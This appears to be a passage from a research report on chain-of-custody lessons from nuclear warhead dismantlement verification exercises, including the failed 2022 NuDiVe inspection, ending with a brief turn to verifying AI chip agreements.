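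That scenario suited the question well because, once custody has lapsed, the inspectors have no further physical evidence and must decide how much of the host's explanation to believe. The researchers controlled the technical information and the human factors, and observed how each affected the inspectors' assessment. They collected the students' views through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and feedback during play.

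Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues published the results in a 2018 book, *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. According to a review by Brunts (2020), they found that trust played a "subtle but powerful role" and warned against treating verification as a purely technical process. *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security*, King's College London's summary of its research, adds that personal relations between hosts and inspectors influenced technical assessments and could be manipulated to change the outcome.

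The study supports the claim that trust affects inspectors' judgements, but it does not support any estimate of how much. Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, describe the data as qualitative. The participants were students, and professional inspectors might be harder to win over, though experience makes no one immune. Brunts notes that the book leaves hostile relationships and deliberate deception for further research, and expects trust to matter far more in those cases.

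The findings also cast doubt on the inspectors' high confidence in 2009. Their report from that exercise based its conclusion on three things: they had been able to use every technique they considered necessary, the barrier had given the right result four times, and Torland's cooperation had been exemplary. The first two are evidence about custody, but the cooperation is a reason to trust Torland, and a cheating host would have tried just as hard to cooperate.

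In 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom warned that one party may mistake its trust in the other for confidence in the process. Relations between inspectors and hosts had grown friendlier as the work went on in 2009. The two countries still wanted them to talk on the spot, because this helps to resolve unforeseen problems. Their main safeguard was a set of clear procedures agreed in advance. For example, the parties could decide before an inspection what evidence would excuse a broken seal and what would require a new measurement, so that inspectors would not have to decide this alongside a host they had come to like.

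## The UK–US exercises and the Quad's LETTERPRESS simulation

Britain was also practising verification with the United States, with less publicity and much more access. A 1958 agreement allows the two countries to exchange classified information about nuclear weapons, so they could test methods on real warheads in working weapons plants. If an information barrier leaked, only people already cleared by both governments would see the secret. The fullest official account, covering the first 15 years of this work, is the *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2015) from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American weapons plants.

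The two sides first met in October 2000. The following April, American and British scientists measured warheads and warhead components at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment while a dismantlement programme was under way. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, concludes that the warheads must have been Chevaline, which Britain was retiring. The visit gave the Americans a rare chance to try their detectors on a weapon from outside their own arsenal.

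Plant, who used to work in the British programme, attributes the lack of publicity partly to the Bush administration's coolness towards verification. That doesn't explain why the two governments waited until President Obama's second term to acknowledge the work.

### Rehearsals at Burghfield and Pantex

In a May 2002 exercise, the Americans played a foreign delegation visiting Burghfield, where Britain assembles and dismantles its warheads. The visitors were to learn as much as they could and note any mistakes the host made. While the teams negotiated the visit, minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust, but the teams later began to talk constructively and reached compromises.

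Burghfield briefed selected staff and then let them answer questions. Some of the questions were searching, but the staff gave away no secrets. When the British visited Pantex in 2006, staff at the American plant gave scripted answers that the plant had reviewed in advance. The scripts were meant to prevent leaks, but they made the visitors wonder whether the people they were talking to really worked there. The visitors grew more confident as they got more information, but the scripts could not have reassured them, because a host with something to hide would have used scripts too.

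The National Nuclear Security Administration adds that the British could not have had the same access to Pantex at an unclassified level. This limits how far the results apply to inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons, who would have to be shown less.

In 2008 the UK and US returned to Burghfield for two weeks to practise chain of custody during the dismantlement of two warheads, one based on uranium and the other on plutonium. Video surveillance was notional, and a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory stood in for the information barrier.

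Two of the lessons were about misunderstandings. The players needed written procedures before they started, so that they did not have to step out of their roles to make decisions on the spot. Inspectors also had to brief the next shift carefully. If the evening shift accepted an explanation for a scratched seal but didn't pass it on, the morning shift could easily mistake the scratch for tampering.

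### Working together on custody technology

From 2006, specialists from both countries met regularly to compare tags, seals and tamper-indicating enclosures. At the first workshop, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, they tried out several kinds side by side. These included reflective particle tags, fibre-optic devices and an "ultrasonic intrinsic tag", which uses ultrasound to identify an object by its internal structure.

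After the 2008 exercise, the UK and the US paid more attention to enclosures for the monitoring equipment. The British concentrated on a surveillance camera called WAMCAM, and the Americans on enclosures with optical fibre built in. Both countries used versions of these in their next exercise, in 2011. At the debriefing, the participants agreed that enclosures needed further work.

A workshop on authentication in March 2009 was less conclusive. Several of the technologies were less useful than the participants had expected. Participants also found that "authentication" meant different things to different communities, and that even IAEA safeguards specialists had different priorities from people working on arms control. A more serious disagreement arose in the exercise that followed.

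### The dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead

The largest exercise ran from July 2010 to December 2011. Britain played Avalonia, the host, and the United States played Tachonia, the inspector. Both fictional countries had nuclear weapons. The aim was to find out how two such countries could verify each other's compliance with a treaty to reduce their arsenals (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*).

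The teams negotiated for about 18 months, first over the measuring and custody equipment and then over the detailed procedures for using it. One joint working group dealt with custody and another with ways of measuring the warhead without opening it. There was also a familiarization visit. In November 2011 the Tachonian inspectors came to Burghfield, where the hosts dismantled a detailed mock-up of a nuclear device in an operating nuclear facility. The mock-up contained real fissile material and imitation high explosive, so the detectors had much more realistic material to measure than the cobalt-60 used in the UK–Norway exercises.

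After a dismantlement, it is fairly easy to confirm that the right container holds some fissile material, but much harder to confirm that it holds all of the material, because no instrument can yet do this directly with confidence. The alternative is to check that there is none anywhere else, but the National Nuclear Security Administration points out that this depends on being able to define and measure "everywhere".

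The teams set up a controlled boundary around the dismantlement work so that inspectors who could rely on it would have less need to examine the surrounding building. *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (Tanner, Benz and colleagues, 2014) describes this boundary, which combined cameras, tamper-indicating panels and enclosures, seals, unique identifiers and radiation portals. Such a boundary would have helped the Norwegian inspectors in December 2010, who could not approach the walls.

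This exercise used more than 100 tags and seals. Host staff took the reference pictures while an inspector watched. An American inspector also used optical polarimetry, which measures how a material changes the polarisation of light. Polarised light can, for example, reveal stress in clear plastic even when the surface looks undamaged.

The public record has less detail on how the teams kept custody of the measuring equipment. Their objectives included authenticating it and running a full chain-of-custody regime. They used tamper-indicating enclosures, but the joint report gives no step-by-step account of where each instrument was between uses, who could reach it, or who released it for the next measurement. This gap is significant because tampering would be most likely between uses.

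The report acknowledges a conflict between preserving the host's certification and the inspector's authentication. In one small example, someone had to enter the sealed clock's secret key by hand to keep the certification valid.

### A quarrel over the inspector's tests

The best-documented dispute in the exercise was about who had a say in authentication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes Hauck and Russell's account, which shows that the two teams started with different expectations.

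The Tachonian inspectors did not expect to have to justify the tests they wanted to do, or explain why they recommended or rejected equipment. The Avalonian hosts expected to take an equal part in authentication. One of their worries was that a badly handled test could lead to "wrongful non-verification", in which the inspectors failed to confirm that an honest host had kept the treaty.

The inspectors found the hosts' requests "intrusive and controlling" and rebuffed them. The hosts then became less confident that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

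Both sides had good reasons for their positions. Explaining every test may show a dishonest host what to hide, but an honest host that knows nothing about the tests cannot challenge a false result. Neither side could infer the other's motives from its behaviour, because a cheating host would also have asked questions, and an inspector looking for a pretext to accuse the host would also have refused to answer.

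The Trilateral Initiative had faced the same problem in reverse, since host officials might have rejected the IAEA's equipment without explanation.

A possible compromise would be to let the inspector reject any unit without giving a reason, provided the rejection does not count against the host. To allege tampering, the inspector would have to produce evidence that both sides could examine. The compromise would work best with a stock of identical units, so that the inspector could choose a replacement at random. The parties would need to limit the number of rejections, or an inspector could use them to stall the inspection.

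The two governments reviewed the exercise at a second authentication workshop in 2014. Support for developing equipment jointly had grown, and they were already developing a radiation portal monitor this way, which checks what passes through a doorway. They intended the host to certify the monitor and the inspector to authenticate it at the same time. Joint development should prevent some arguments about what is inside a machine, but the inspector may still want to run tests that it prefers not to explain.

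### A measurement that needed more explaining

Another problem involved TRADS, an instrument that estimates the minimum mass of plutonium-239 in a container and checks the plutonium's isotopes. The 2011 exercise showed that its mass estimate depended crucially on assumptions about the object. The instrument's information barrier sits in a tamper-indicating steel box.

The two countries could investigate this without time pressure. In April 2013 they measured the mock-up again, partly to understand the results of the exercise. In July 2014 they measured the fissile material without the surrounding material, arranged in several shapes.

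An inspector under a real treaty could do neither, because the warhead would be in pieces and its construction would be secret. If an honest host's warhead did not fit the instrument's assumptions, it might fail the measurement just as it would if some of the plutonium were missing.

An earlier measurement campaign suggests a better way to record such results. At Lawrence Livermore in June 2005, British and American specialists measured objects without knowing what they were. They then received a declaration about each object and had to agree whether their measurements were consistent with it, inconsistent or inconclusive. They learned what the objects were only afterwards. Because "inconclusive" was an option, a puzzling result need not count as evidence of cheating. A barrier with only a green and a red light has no such option, so the parties would have to agree beforehand on when a red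 light means "measure again".

### How two programmes became four countries

Britain was the link between the countries that became the Quad. It had worked with the United States since 2000 and with Norway since 2007, and it had a smaller programme with Sweden on detecting explosives and designing a dismantlement facility. In late 2015 it hosted an exploratory meeting of all four countries. The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) describes the project as building on the UK–Norway Initiative and the UK–US exercises.

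Including Norway and Sweden meant giving up the main advantage of the UK–US programme, because neither country may receive secret weapon information. According to Plant, it was also the first time the Americans had worked on verification research with countries that had no nuclear weapons.

The four countries spent two years preparing their first exercise. *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* (2016), from Sandia National Laboratories, lists five working groups, for management, protocol, simulation, technology and training. The technology group chose from a range of custody devices. The partners wanted a realistic, repeatable exercise using objects that resembled weapons but revealed nothing about how to make one.

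### LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington

The LETTERPRESS exercise took place over two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in eastern England. Much of the infrastructure for handling warheads was still there. The players used cases and containers from the WE177, a British free-fall bomb that left service in 1998, and followed realistic handling procedures.

Earlier exercises had concentrated on dismantlement. LETTERPRESS covered the period before it, from the removal of warheads from deployment to their delivery for dismantlement. Plant considers this earlier stage politically more significant, because governments might want to monitor withdrawals long before they are ready to let anyone observe dismantlement. Starting at this stage also responds to the 2009 inspectors' complaint that custody had begun too late.

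The players tested custody during storage and transport. They also checked the warheads that would stay in service and compared them with those due for dismantlement. The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership does not specify what they compared. If they compared radiation measurements, a match would be evidence that the warheads due for dismantlement were of the same type as those the armed forces still relied on. This would help solve the initialization problem.

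Another task was to confirm that the site declaration, the host's list of what it held at the base, was complete. Chain of custody cannot confirm this, because inspectors could follow ten declared warheads perfectly and never learn about an undeclared eleventh. They also have to look for undeclared objects, for instance by matching every container to an entry on the list and taking absence measurements of containers declared empty. The Quad's statement mentions equipment and techniques for checking completeness but does not identify them.

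The published findings are favourable but general. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the multinational inspection body succeeded within the exercise and that states with and without nuclear weapons could both contribute. A senior Swedish participant told Plant that no other two weeks had been as instructive.

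This is encouraging evidence that a mixed team can do the work, but it comes from people who ran or took part in the exercise. In April 2018 the Quad was preparing an evaluation report based on feedback from players and planners. In October 2019, Plant wrote that the partners had given only very general briefings and that no detailed exercise report was public. The official statement does not mention broken seals, missing items, or how the inspectors resolved any discrepancies.

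### What the Quad did next

In 2017 the National Nuclear Security Administration presented LETTERPRESS as one of many exercises to come, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017). Plant thought a repeat was unlikely because it would be expensive and he estimated the whole British verification programme's budget at only £2–3 million a year.

Plant also noticed that the Quad promised a "model verification protocol" in 2016, which would have been close to a draft set of treaty rules, but by 2018 was promising "model verification strategies". Plant suspects that Britain and the United States had become uncomfortable with anything resembling a real commitment. That is a plausible reading of the two documents, but there may have been other reasons, such as disagreement about the details.

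LETTERPRESS had some influence outside the Quad. NTI reports that Britain later took members of the International Partnership to RAF Honington, where participants described some of the lessons.

The Quad continued beyond 2019, the end date that Mayhew and colleagues give. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(11) Nuclear Disarmament Verifications* (2023) quotes a working paper by the four governments, dated November 2021. The governments planned to study verification strategies and technologies separately until 2022, and then combine the results in a joint product, "possibly including an exercise", during the following Non-Proliferation Treaty review cycle. That cycle was due to end with a conference in 2026. As of December 2026, there seems to be no public account of a second Quad exercise or of the joint product.

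### Telling a mistake from cheating

The equipment in the 2011 exercise gave inspectors several independent ways to investigate anything unexpected. If they had found a broken seal on one panel of the room within a room, they could have checked whether a camera showed someone bumping into the panel and whether a radiation portal had detected anything leaving. If the camera showed an accident and the portal had detected nothing, they could have concluded that cheating was unlikely.

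A warhead has fewer layers of protection during transport. The 2009 inspectors found that vehicles are hard to seal, so inspectors would have to rely more on records at this stage. In LETTERPRESS, inspectors could check two groups of warheads and a site declaration against one another. If a container is missing from the list of withdrawn warheads but appears on the list of active ones, the cause may well be a clerical error. A container on neither list is much more worrying. Matching lists show only that the containers are accounted for, and inspectors would have to measure a container to find out whether the host had swapped its contents.

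Neither method would have settled the dispute over authentication, because it was about the other side's motives for asking or refusing, which seals and cameras can't record. The teams could have avoided much of the dispute by agreeing at the start which tests the inspectors had to explain.

Neither the joint UK–US report nor the Quad's statement describes a host that deliberately cheated. These exercises, like the one in 2009, therefore give no measure of how often inspectors would mistake cheating for an accident or the reverse.

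A mixed team like the one at Honington might be better at telling them apart, because inspectors from a nuclear-weapon state know what normal work in a weapons store looks like. An American inspector, for example, might recognise an odd-looking handling step as routine. But if the reason for the step was classified, a Swedish colleague would have to take the American's word for it.

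## The International Partnership's exercises and the inspection that failed in 2022

At the end of the International Partnership's 2022 exercise, the inspectors could not rule out that nuclear material had gone missing. The organisers released the procedures, both teams' reports and the evaluators' criticisms, so outsiders can trace how custody broke down. The Quad, by contrast, never published a detailed account of LETTERPRESS.

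### Fourteen steps and a first exercise

The partnership divides a warhead's path to disposal into 14 steps. In steps 1 to 5, the warhead is removed from its missile or aircraft, stored, and taken to the dismantlement plant. In steps 6 to 10, the warhead is stored at the plant, moved to the dismantlement area and dismantled, and its separated components are then moved and stored. In the last four steps, the components go to monitored storage elsewhere and then to disposal.

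Members talked through steps 6 to 10 at a one-day meeting in June 2017. Dunn's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* (2017) reports broad agreement that tags and seals could keep track of containers inside the plant. But participants stressed that a seal proves little unless someone has measured what the container holds. Safety also limits the choice of seal. An electronic seal might put energy into the weapon, and a seal must not delay staff who have to open the container in an emergency.

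The meeting's participants set aside the problem of equipment by assuming that the inspectors' instruments had already been authenticated and were at the plant under dual seal, ready for use.

The first practical test of step 8, the dismantlement itself, was the Nuclear Disarmament Verification exercise (NuDiVe) in September 2019. Germany and France organised it at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre in Germany with laboratories licensed to handle radioactive sources. Jakeem (2020), in *Towards Nuclear Disarmament with Monitoring and Verification*, counts 22 participants from 11 countries. Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise* counts about 30 experts from 13 countries, perhaps because it includes people who were not role-playing.

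Dismantlement is the hardest step for custody because inspectors have to give up the seals on one container, let the host work out of sight, and then start a new chain of custody for several containers with different contents. In the exercise at Jülich, inspectors checked the area immediately before and after a notional dismantlement in the fictional state of Urania. Urania's staff restricted what the inspectors could see.

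The organisers concluded that multilateral verification is possible with both nuclear-weapon states and other states taking part (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, 2020, in *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification*). Like the 2009 result, this is little help in judging whether the inspectors would detect cheating.

The 2019 evaluators thought the inspectors might have saved effort, particularly in placing and checking seals, if they had first considered where the risk of diversion was greatest. The evaluators also wanted more flexible procedures. Universität Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* shows how the organisers tried to meet both requests. They treated some seals as already in place and added a short checklist to the long written procedures, but the checklist later contributed to the inspection's failure.

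### The plan for 2022

The second NuDiVe took place in the same building from 4 to 8 April 2022. According to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022), 24 experts from the United States, France and nine states without nuclear weapons played the hosts, the inspectors and the evaluators. The fictional host state, now called Ipindovia, had agreed to halve its arsenal of 1,000 warheads. The inspectors were to verify the dismantlement of one warhead from a cruise missile, after workers in another building had notionally removed the explosive.

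A solution of californium-252 and barium-133 stood in for the plutonium. Californium emits neutrons and barium emits gamma rays, so the neutron and gamma-ray detectors both had something to measure, unlike in 2009. The source imitated only about 50 grams of plutonium, roughly the smallest amount the exercise's portal monitor could detect when there was little shielding.

The portal monitor stood in the hallway outside the dismantlement room. Each person or container stayed between the monitor's two pillars for 20 seconds, and coloured lights signalled gamma rays or neutrons. The host kept the monitor's laptop closed whenever the warhead or its nuclear material was near, so the lights acted as an information barrier.

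Five cameras covered the hallway, the equipment room and one another. A gamma camera from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency showed where in a room gamma rays were coming from. This saved a lot of work, because in 2019 a host had to move a hand-held detector along the walls and floor while an inspector gave directions. The inspectors also had adhesive seals with reflective particles for doors, equipment and possible exits, and the IAEA's electronic fibre-optic seal for the container that would hold the nuclear material.

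### Hashes of photographs and video

The inspectors needed to know that the host had not edited the photographs and video before releasing them. While an inspector watched, host staff compressed the files into one archive and ran SHA-256, a standard algorithm that computes a 64-character string, called a hash, from any file. Even a small change to the file produces a different hash. The inspector read part of the hash to a colleague in the inspectors' office, who wrote it down. When the host later released the archive, the inspectors could run the algorithm again and check the result against what the colleague had written.

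This method lets the host hold the files and review them for secrets, but not alter them unnoticed. It suits managed access well because the hash reveals nothing sensitive.

The written procedure weakened the hash check, however. Inspectors were to note only 12 of the 64 characters, and one instruction has the colleague in the office write down only six. Each character has 16 possible values, so six characters allow about 17 million combinations. A host could make tiny changes to a doctored video until its hash ended in the right six characters, which would take a computer seconds at most. Twelve characters allow about 280 trillion combinations. A graphics card that tested 10 billion a second would need about eight hours, which a state could easily manage. Writing down all 64 characters would remove the problem.

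A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash, not that the camera was working or pointing at the right thing. If the host has to cut a sensitive minute from the video, the hash of the whole archive will no longer match, so hashing many short files would be better than hashing one long one.

### Radiation templates

A radiation template is a stored measurement of an object's radiation that an instrument can compare with a later measurement. A match gives inspectors good evidence that the object is unchanged. The 2022 exercise used Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System, or TRIS, which measures gamma rays and keeps the secret data on one of its two processors.

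TRIS produces and stores a template as follows:

1. The machine tests its casing for tampering. It also computes hashes of its own software, which the inspector compares with agreed values.
2. The host and the inspector each plug in a small memory device holding a random number. From these numbers the machine creates a private key and a matching public key, and each party takes a copy of the public one.
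3. After calibration, the machine measures the object in its container.
4. The machine signs the template with the private key and stores it on a memory device that the host keeps.

The host can keep the secret template but cannot alter it unnoticed, because a false signature would fail a check against the inspector's public key. Both parties supply a random number, so neither has to trust the other to create the key.

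The inspector still has to trust the machine, because a rigged one could keep a clean copy of its software just for the hash check. The evaluators complained that the inspectors had not kept continuous knowledge of TRIS, and warned that this "could lead to a situation in which all future disarmament could be fake". They considered this far more serious than losing the material from one warhead, presumably because one rigged machine could pass every object it measured from then on.

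TRIS had also shaken almost to pieces during shipping, and the Sandia team, which was on the host side in the game, had to reassemble it. Under a real treaty, the inspectors would have to treat a machine reassembled by the host as new and authenticate it again.

### Keeping instruments in a sealed box

Custody of the equipment was only notional in the 2009 exercise, but at Jülich the teams practised part of it with real seals. Authenticated equipment went into a storage box in the equipment room, under camera surveillance. Before opening the box, a host photographed the seal, broke it and stuck the remains on a record sheet. Anything taken out had to stay in an inspector's view. If it did not, the inspectors had to check its identification number or start the dispute procedure.

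The sealing kit included the camera, so once the kit was locked in its box, nobody could photograph the seal on the outside. The procedure therefore had the host prepare and photograph the last seal before the kit was packed. An inspector then kept the seal in view until it was on the box.

This is a sensible routine, and much more specific than anything published about the 2011 UK–US exercise, but the players didn't follow it consistently. The evaluators found that people had not resealed the box after each opening, and that one host repeatedly acted alone, which raised questions about where equipment was when it should have been in the box.

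### How the inspectors lost the container

On Wednesday 6 April the inspectors checked old seals, applied new ones and tested the cameras, all of which took longer than they expected. A host moved a camera during the checks without being asked, so the teams had to reposition and reseal some cameras. On Thursday morning they swept the rooms. In the afternoon the warhead arrived in its container, TRIS matched it to its earlier template, and host staff carried out the notional dismantlement.

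Under the procedures, the host had to fit the electronic seal to the container of nuclear material in the dismantlement room, with two inspectors watching, before moving it. What happened instead went roughly like this:

1. The teams agreed to seal and remove the empty warhead container and the container of other components first. An inspector watched the entrance throughout, so this change probably did no harm by itself, but the most important container stayed unsealed for longer.
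2. Host staff proposed fitting the electronic seal in the equipment room. The inspectors on the spot agreed without consulting their team leader.
3. The unsealed container went through the portal monitor and into the equipment room. Nobody had swept this room or sealed its possible exits, because the plan never called for nuclear material to go there. The container stood at the back, in view of only one camera.
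4. The one inspector present talked with several hosts in the hallway. Meanwhile another host entered the room, rummaged in an equipment box and left without approaching the container.
5. The group came back, with as many as six hosts to one inspector. While the inspector was busy with the seal, the host who had opened the box leaned over the container.
6. The laptop for reading the seal failed. Technical staff brought in a second one, which nobody had declared authenticated. It showed that the seal was closed but had no record of the sealing.
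7. A second inspector arrived, sent the surplus hosts out and had the first inspector replaced by a fresh one. The only camera with a view of the container then froze and went blank for more than 20 minutes.
8. The picture returned shortly before the container moved to the measurement room, where TRIS recorded a new template. The container then left the building.

Much of this comes from the inspectors' own review of the video. The accounts give no exact times, so the laptop may have failed after the second inspector arrived. They also disagree on some important points:

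| Point in dispute | Hosts' report | Inspectors' report |
|---|---|---|
| Why the sealing moved to another room | Hosts wrongly thought the only suitable laptop was there and had to stay connected to the cameras | Hosts kept inspectors out of the dismantlement room for security reasons, then said the computer could not be moved |
| Whether anyone lost sight of the container | One or two inspectors always had it in sight | It stood alone for a time |
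| Video coverage | Available most of the time, with parts missing | No view of the container for more than 20 minutes |

On the second point, the inspectors are more credible because they had the video and were admitting a mistake by one of their own. On the third, the German Federal Foreign Office and French Ministry of Europe and Foreign Affairs say that the outage was shorter, lasting a few minutes, and that one of the room's two cameras kept working. That camera would have been little help if the container was out of its view.

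The laptop was a weak point even before it failed, because it was a host employee's personal computer. Its owner was using it until the sealing began, so the inspectors had not checked it or kept it under seal. The evaluators pointed out that it could have put malicious code into the electronic seal. The second laptop could not rule this out, because it might have repeated whatever a corrupted seal reported.

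### The inspectors' storage device

In a separate breach the same day, the inspectors brought a storage device and asked the host to copy data onto it. Host staff plugged the device into the authenticated terminal, copied the files and handed it back.

The device put both sides at risk. It could have copied secret data or altered the terminal's software, after which nobody could fully trust the records or hashes the terminal produced. The host had good reason to refuse the request but accepted it, probably because it seemed practical and the atmosphere was friendly. The agreed method used memory cards from the sealed storage box, with numbers that the inspectors had recorded.

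A milder problem arose when the inspectors asked for a copy of the gamma camera's picture, for which there was no procedure. The teams declared the camera's computer authenticated on the spot and computed the hash on it. Declaring a computer authenticated does not make it trustworthy, but both teams at least knew what they were accepting.

### Why the new template could not repair the record

Participants in the 2017 meeting had suggested that templates might help inspectors recover from a break in custody. At Jülich the inspectors had one template from before the break and another from after it, but they could not determine from either whether the container's contents had changed in between.

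The earlier template was of the warhead in its original container. Dismantlement had removed the surrounding parts and put the nuclear material in another container, so its radiation would have differed from that template even if nobody had tampered with the material. The later template recorded whatever was in the container after the break. If a host had removed some plutonium in the equipment room, TRIS would have recorded the reduced amount as the new reference, and the material would have matched it in every later check.

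The container was also still on the cart during the new measurement, and nobody had ever measured the cart alone, so the inspectors could not rule out that someone had stuck nuclear material to it. They would have liked to measure the cart separately and repeat the template measurement on a different cart, but by the time they had reviewed the video, both the cart and the container were gone.

A template of the separated material taken in the dismantlement room, before the move, would have been far more useful. A template from an earlier dismantlement of the same type of warhead might also have been, since the scenario assumed that inspectors had already verified several. A match would have been good evidence that the container held the expected object. But Dunn notes that the detector must be in precisely the same position and the room arranged the same way each time, so even an honest host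 might not get a match.

The scenario also included a notional measurement after dismantlement to check that the container held a minimum mass of plutonium. With real equipment, this check could have limited how much plutonium might be missing without detection. It would not have ruled out that someone had removed plutonium in excess of the minimum or swapped in other plutonium.

### Confident hosts and unconvinced inspectors

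On Friday the inspectors reported that they could not determine with confidence that the dismantlement had taken place without diversion. They could not rule out several possibilities, including a hidden opening behind the container, something passing between the container and the host who leaned over it, and material on the cart. They did not want to rely fully even on the two inspectors present during the camera outage, because they might have been distracted, coerced or bribed.

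The hosts were surprised. They accepted part of the blame for moving the container but were confident that nobody could have diverted nuclear material. They asked for the treaty's commission to review the matter.

Both positions are reasonable because the teams were answering different questions. The hosts knew what they had done, and neither team reported any actual diversion. The inspectors had to judge what a dishonest host could have done in the same circumstances, and the evidence left several possibilities open. Some were far-fetched, such as a hidden opening in the wall, which would have been useful only if the host had expected to get the container into that room. The plan did not allow the container there, but the host was the one who proposed the room.

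If the hosts were right, the exercise produced what the Avalonian hosts had feared in 2011, a "wrongful non-verification" of an honest state. Such a result could be damaging under a real treaty. The dispute procedure went from a discussion on the spot to a meeting of the team leaders, and then to a written report with the host's comments for a treaty body to consider, but none of these stages could recover the missing evidence.

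The inspectors' decision was also a good sign. They praised the hosts' cooperation, as the inspectors in 2009 had, but did not count it as evidence that the material was still there.

The exercise's sponsors said less about the outcome in public. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*, which describes a presentation at that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, says the exercises showed that states with and without nuclear weapons can help create a credible process. It doesn't mention that the 2022 inspectors could not confirm the dismantlement.

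### Causes that a real inspection would share

Some of the causes were specific to the exercise. The pandemic had kept the teams from meeting in advance, and the list of players kept changing. Four of the six inspectors had little or no experience of verification, and two of the four hosts who answered a survey described themselves as novices. Some equipment arrived too late for a rehearsal. The organisers had assumed that everyone would study the long procedures at home, but many players relied on the checklist. In places, the checklist gave different numbers of inspectors for the same task.

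The organisers also added to the confusion. They brought in the unchecked laptops, and they sometimes answered questions or did jobs that were the hosts' responsibility. Observers, publicity staff and guests crowded the rooms. A trained inspectorate working in a closed military plant would avoid most of these problems.

Other causes would probably recur:

- Equipment breaks down. A real inspectorate would have approved spares, but it might still find that the nearest one was in the wrong room.
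- A host wants few inspectors inside. At Jülich it first insisted on one inspector for some tasks, while claiming the right to decide how many of its own people were present.
- Inspectors get tired. They wore sealed plastic suits so that they could not carry out radioactive particles, and some became overheated and dizzy. Frequent replacements then made it harder to pass on information.
- A host controls communication. Sometimes an inspector could speak directly to the team leader by phone, and at other times a host relayed the messages.

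The wish to be helpful is harder to classify. An inspector accepted a practical suggestion from the hosts, which is how people normally solve problems at work. Experienced inspectors would be more suspicious, but might become less so after verifying dozens of warheads with the same hosts.

Even a rare lapse would matter under a large treaty. Ipindovia had 500 warheads to dismantle. If each dismantlement had an independent 1 per cent chance of a comparable break in custody, there would be about a 99 per cent chance of at least one break, and five on average. The parties would therefore need to agree on how to recover from a break as well as on rules to prevent one.

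### What the evaluators wanted to change

The evaluators' clearest recommendation was a two-person rule, under which no inspector works alone. They justified it mainly on safety grounds, but the inspectors also wanted a second person who could confirm what had happened if there was a dispute. The hosts had offered to supply that person, but the inspectors refused because a host could not serve as an independent witness. The two sides compromised on a "floating" inspector, who could watch over colleagues and give an opinion but not carry out any checks.

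The rule would probably have prevented some of the damage. One inspector could have supervised the host fitting the seal while the other watched the container, and a second person might have questioned the move. But the inspectors were reluctant to rely on two of their own colleagues, so the rule would not have been enough without working cameras.

The evaluators also wanted to stop people in the controlled area from changing the procedure on their own. Any change would need approval from the command post, and everyone would have to know about it before anyone acted. A neutral controller could introduce such changes in an exercise, but a real inspection has no controller, so the two team leaders would have to approve them jointly. The 2022 rules already required the leaders' agreement to change the order of steps, so the bigger need was communication good enough that people would follow that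 rule.

This advice conflicts with the 2019 evaluators' request for more flexibility. The parties can resolve the conflict more easily if they consider which mistakes they can correct. Inspectors can repeat a poor sweep of a room before the warhead arrives, but they can't later observe what happened to a container while it was unsealed. The two ministries say that moving the containers and applying the final seals needed the most preparation. Strict rules matter most at those steps, while the teams could safely choose the order in which they check cameras.

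The evaluators also recommended more cameras to remove blind spots, a recovery plan for any new custody device, and a single fixed role for technical staff. They suggested telling inspectors roughly how big the nuclear component was. Without this information, the inspectors had sealed anything that looked like an opening, possibly including some too small for the component to fit through. They spent a large part of the exercise sealing rooms, then allowed the container to be moved to a room they had not sealed.

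A simpler precaution would have been to put one of the ordinary adhesive seals the inspectors had with them on the container before it left the dismantlement room. It would have been adequate for the short time it took to find a working laptop, and it would have made the unwatched minutes much less important. The parties could also agree that nothing leaves the building until the inspectors have reviewed the video of the sealing. At Jülich this would have given the inspectors time to measure the cart, sweep the equipment room and repeat the template.

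### The partnership's later work

The partnership has since entered a fourth phase. Researchers at the University of Hamburg, who helped design both exercises, are building a virtual-reality version of NuDiVe, according to the university's page on disarmament verification. Teams could use it to rehearse the procedures before they travel, which the 2022 players badly needed to do. Researchers could also repeat the same breakdown with different teams and see how often each loses custody. The simulation would be less useful for finding physical problems, such as a machine that has come loose in transit or an unbearably hot plastic suit.

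The Hamburg group has also studied whether a host could hide small amounts of plutonium in shielded waste containers. The portal monitor's 50-gram threshold assumed little shielding. A host that removed 2 kilograms in 50-gram pieces would need 40 trips past the monitor, but good shielding could reduce that number considerably. The group has worked on simulations and experiments with the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre and Germany's radiation protection office.

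At the 2022 treaty conference, members of the partnership said they wanted to practise verification in hostile environments and work out how to verify large numbers of warheads as a system. An exercise with a hostile host would fill the biggest gap left by NuDiVe, since the hosts at Jülich broke the chain of custody unintentionally.

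## Custody of devices in proposals for verifying AI chips

Inspectors checking how a state uses its AI chips might have to look after devices in many data centres for years, whereas the inspectors at Jülich had to look after a few instruments and seals for five days.

States might want such checks because the most capable AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, which are physical, countable and available from few suppliers. Governments could agree, for example, that nobody may widely deploy a powerful new model until it has passed tests for whether it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state that held back alone could fall behind its rivals, so each would want evidence that the others were complying.

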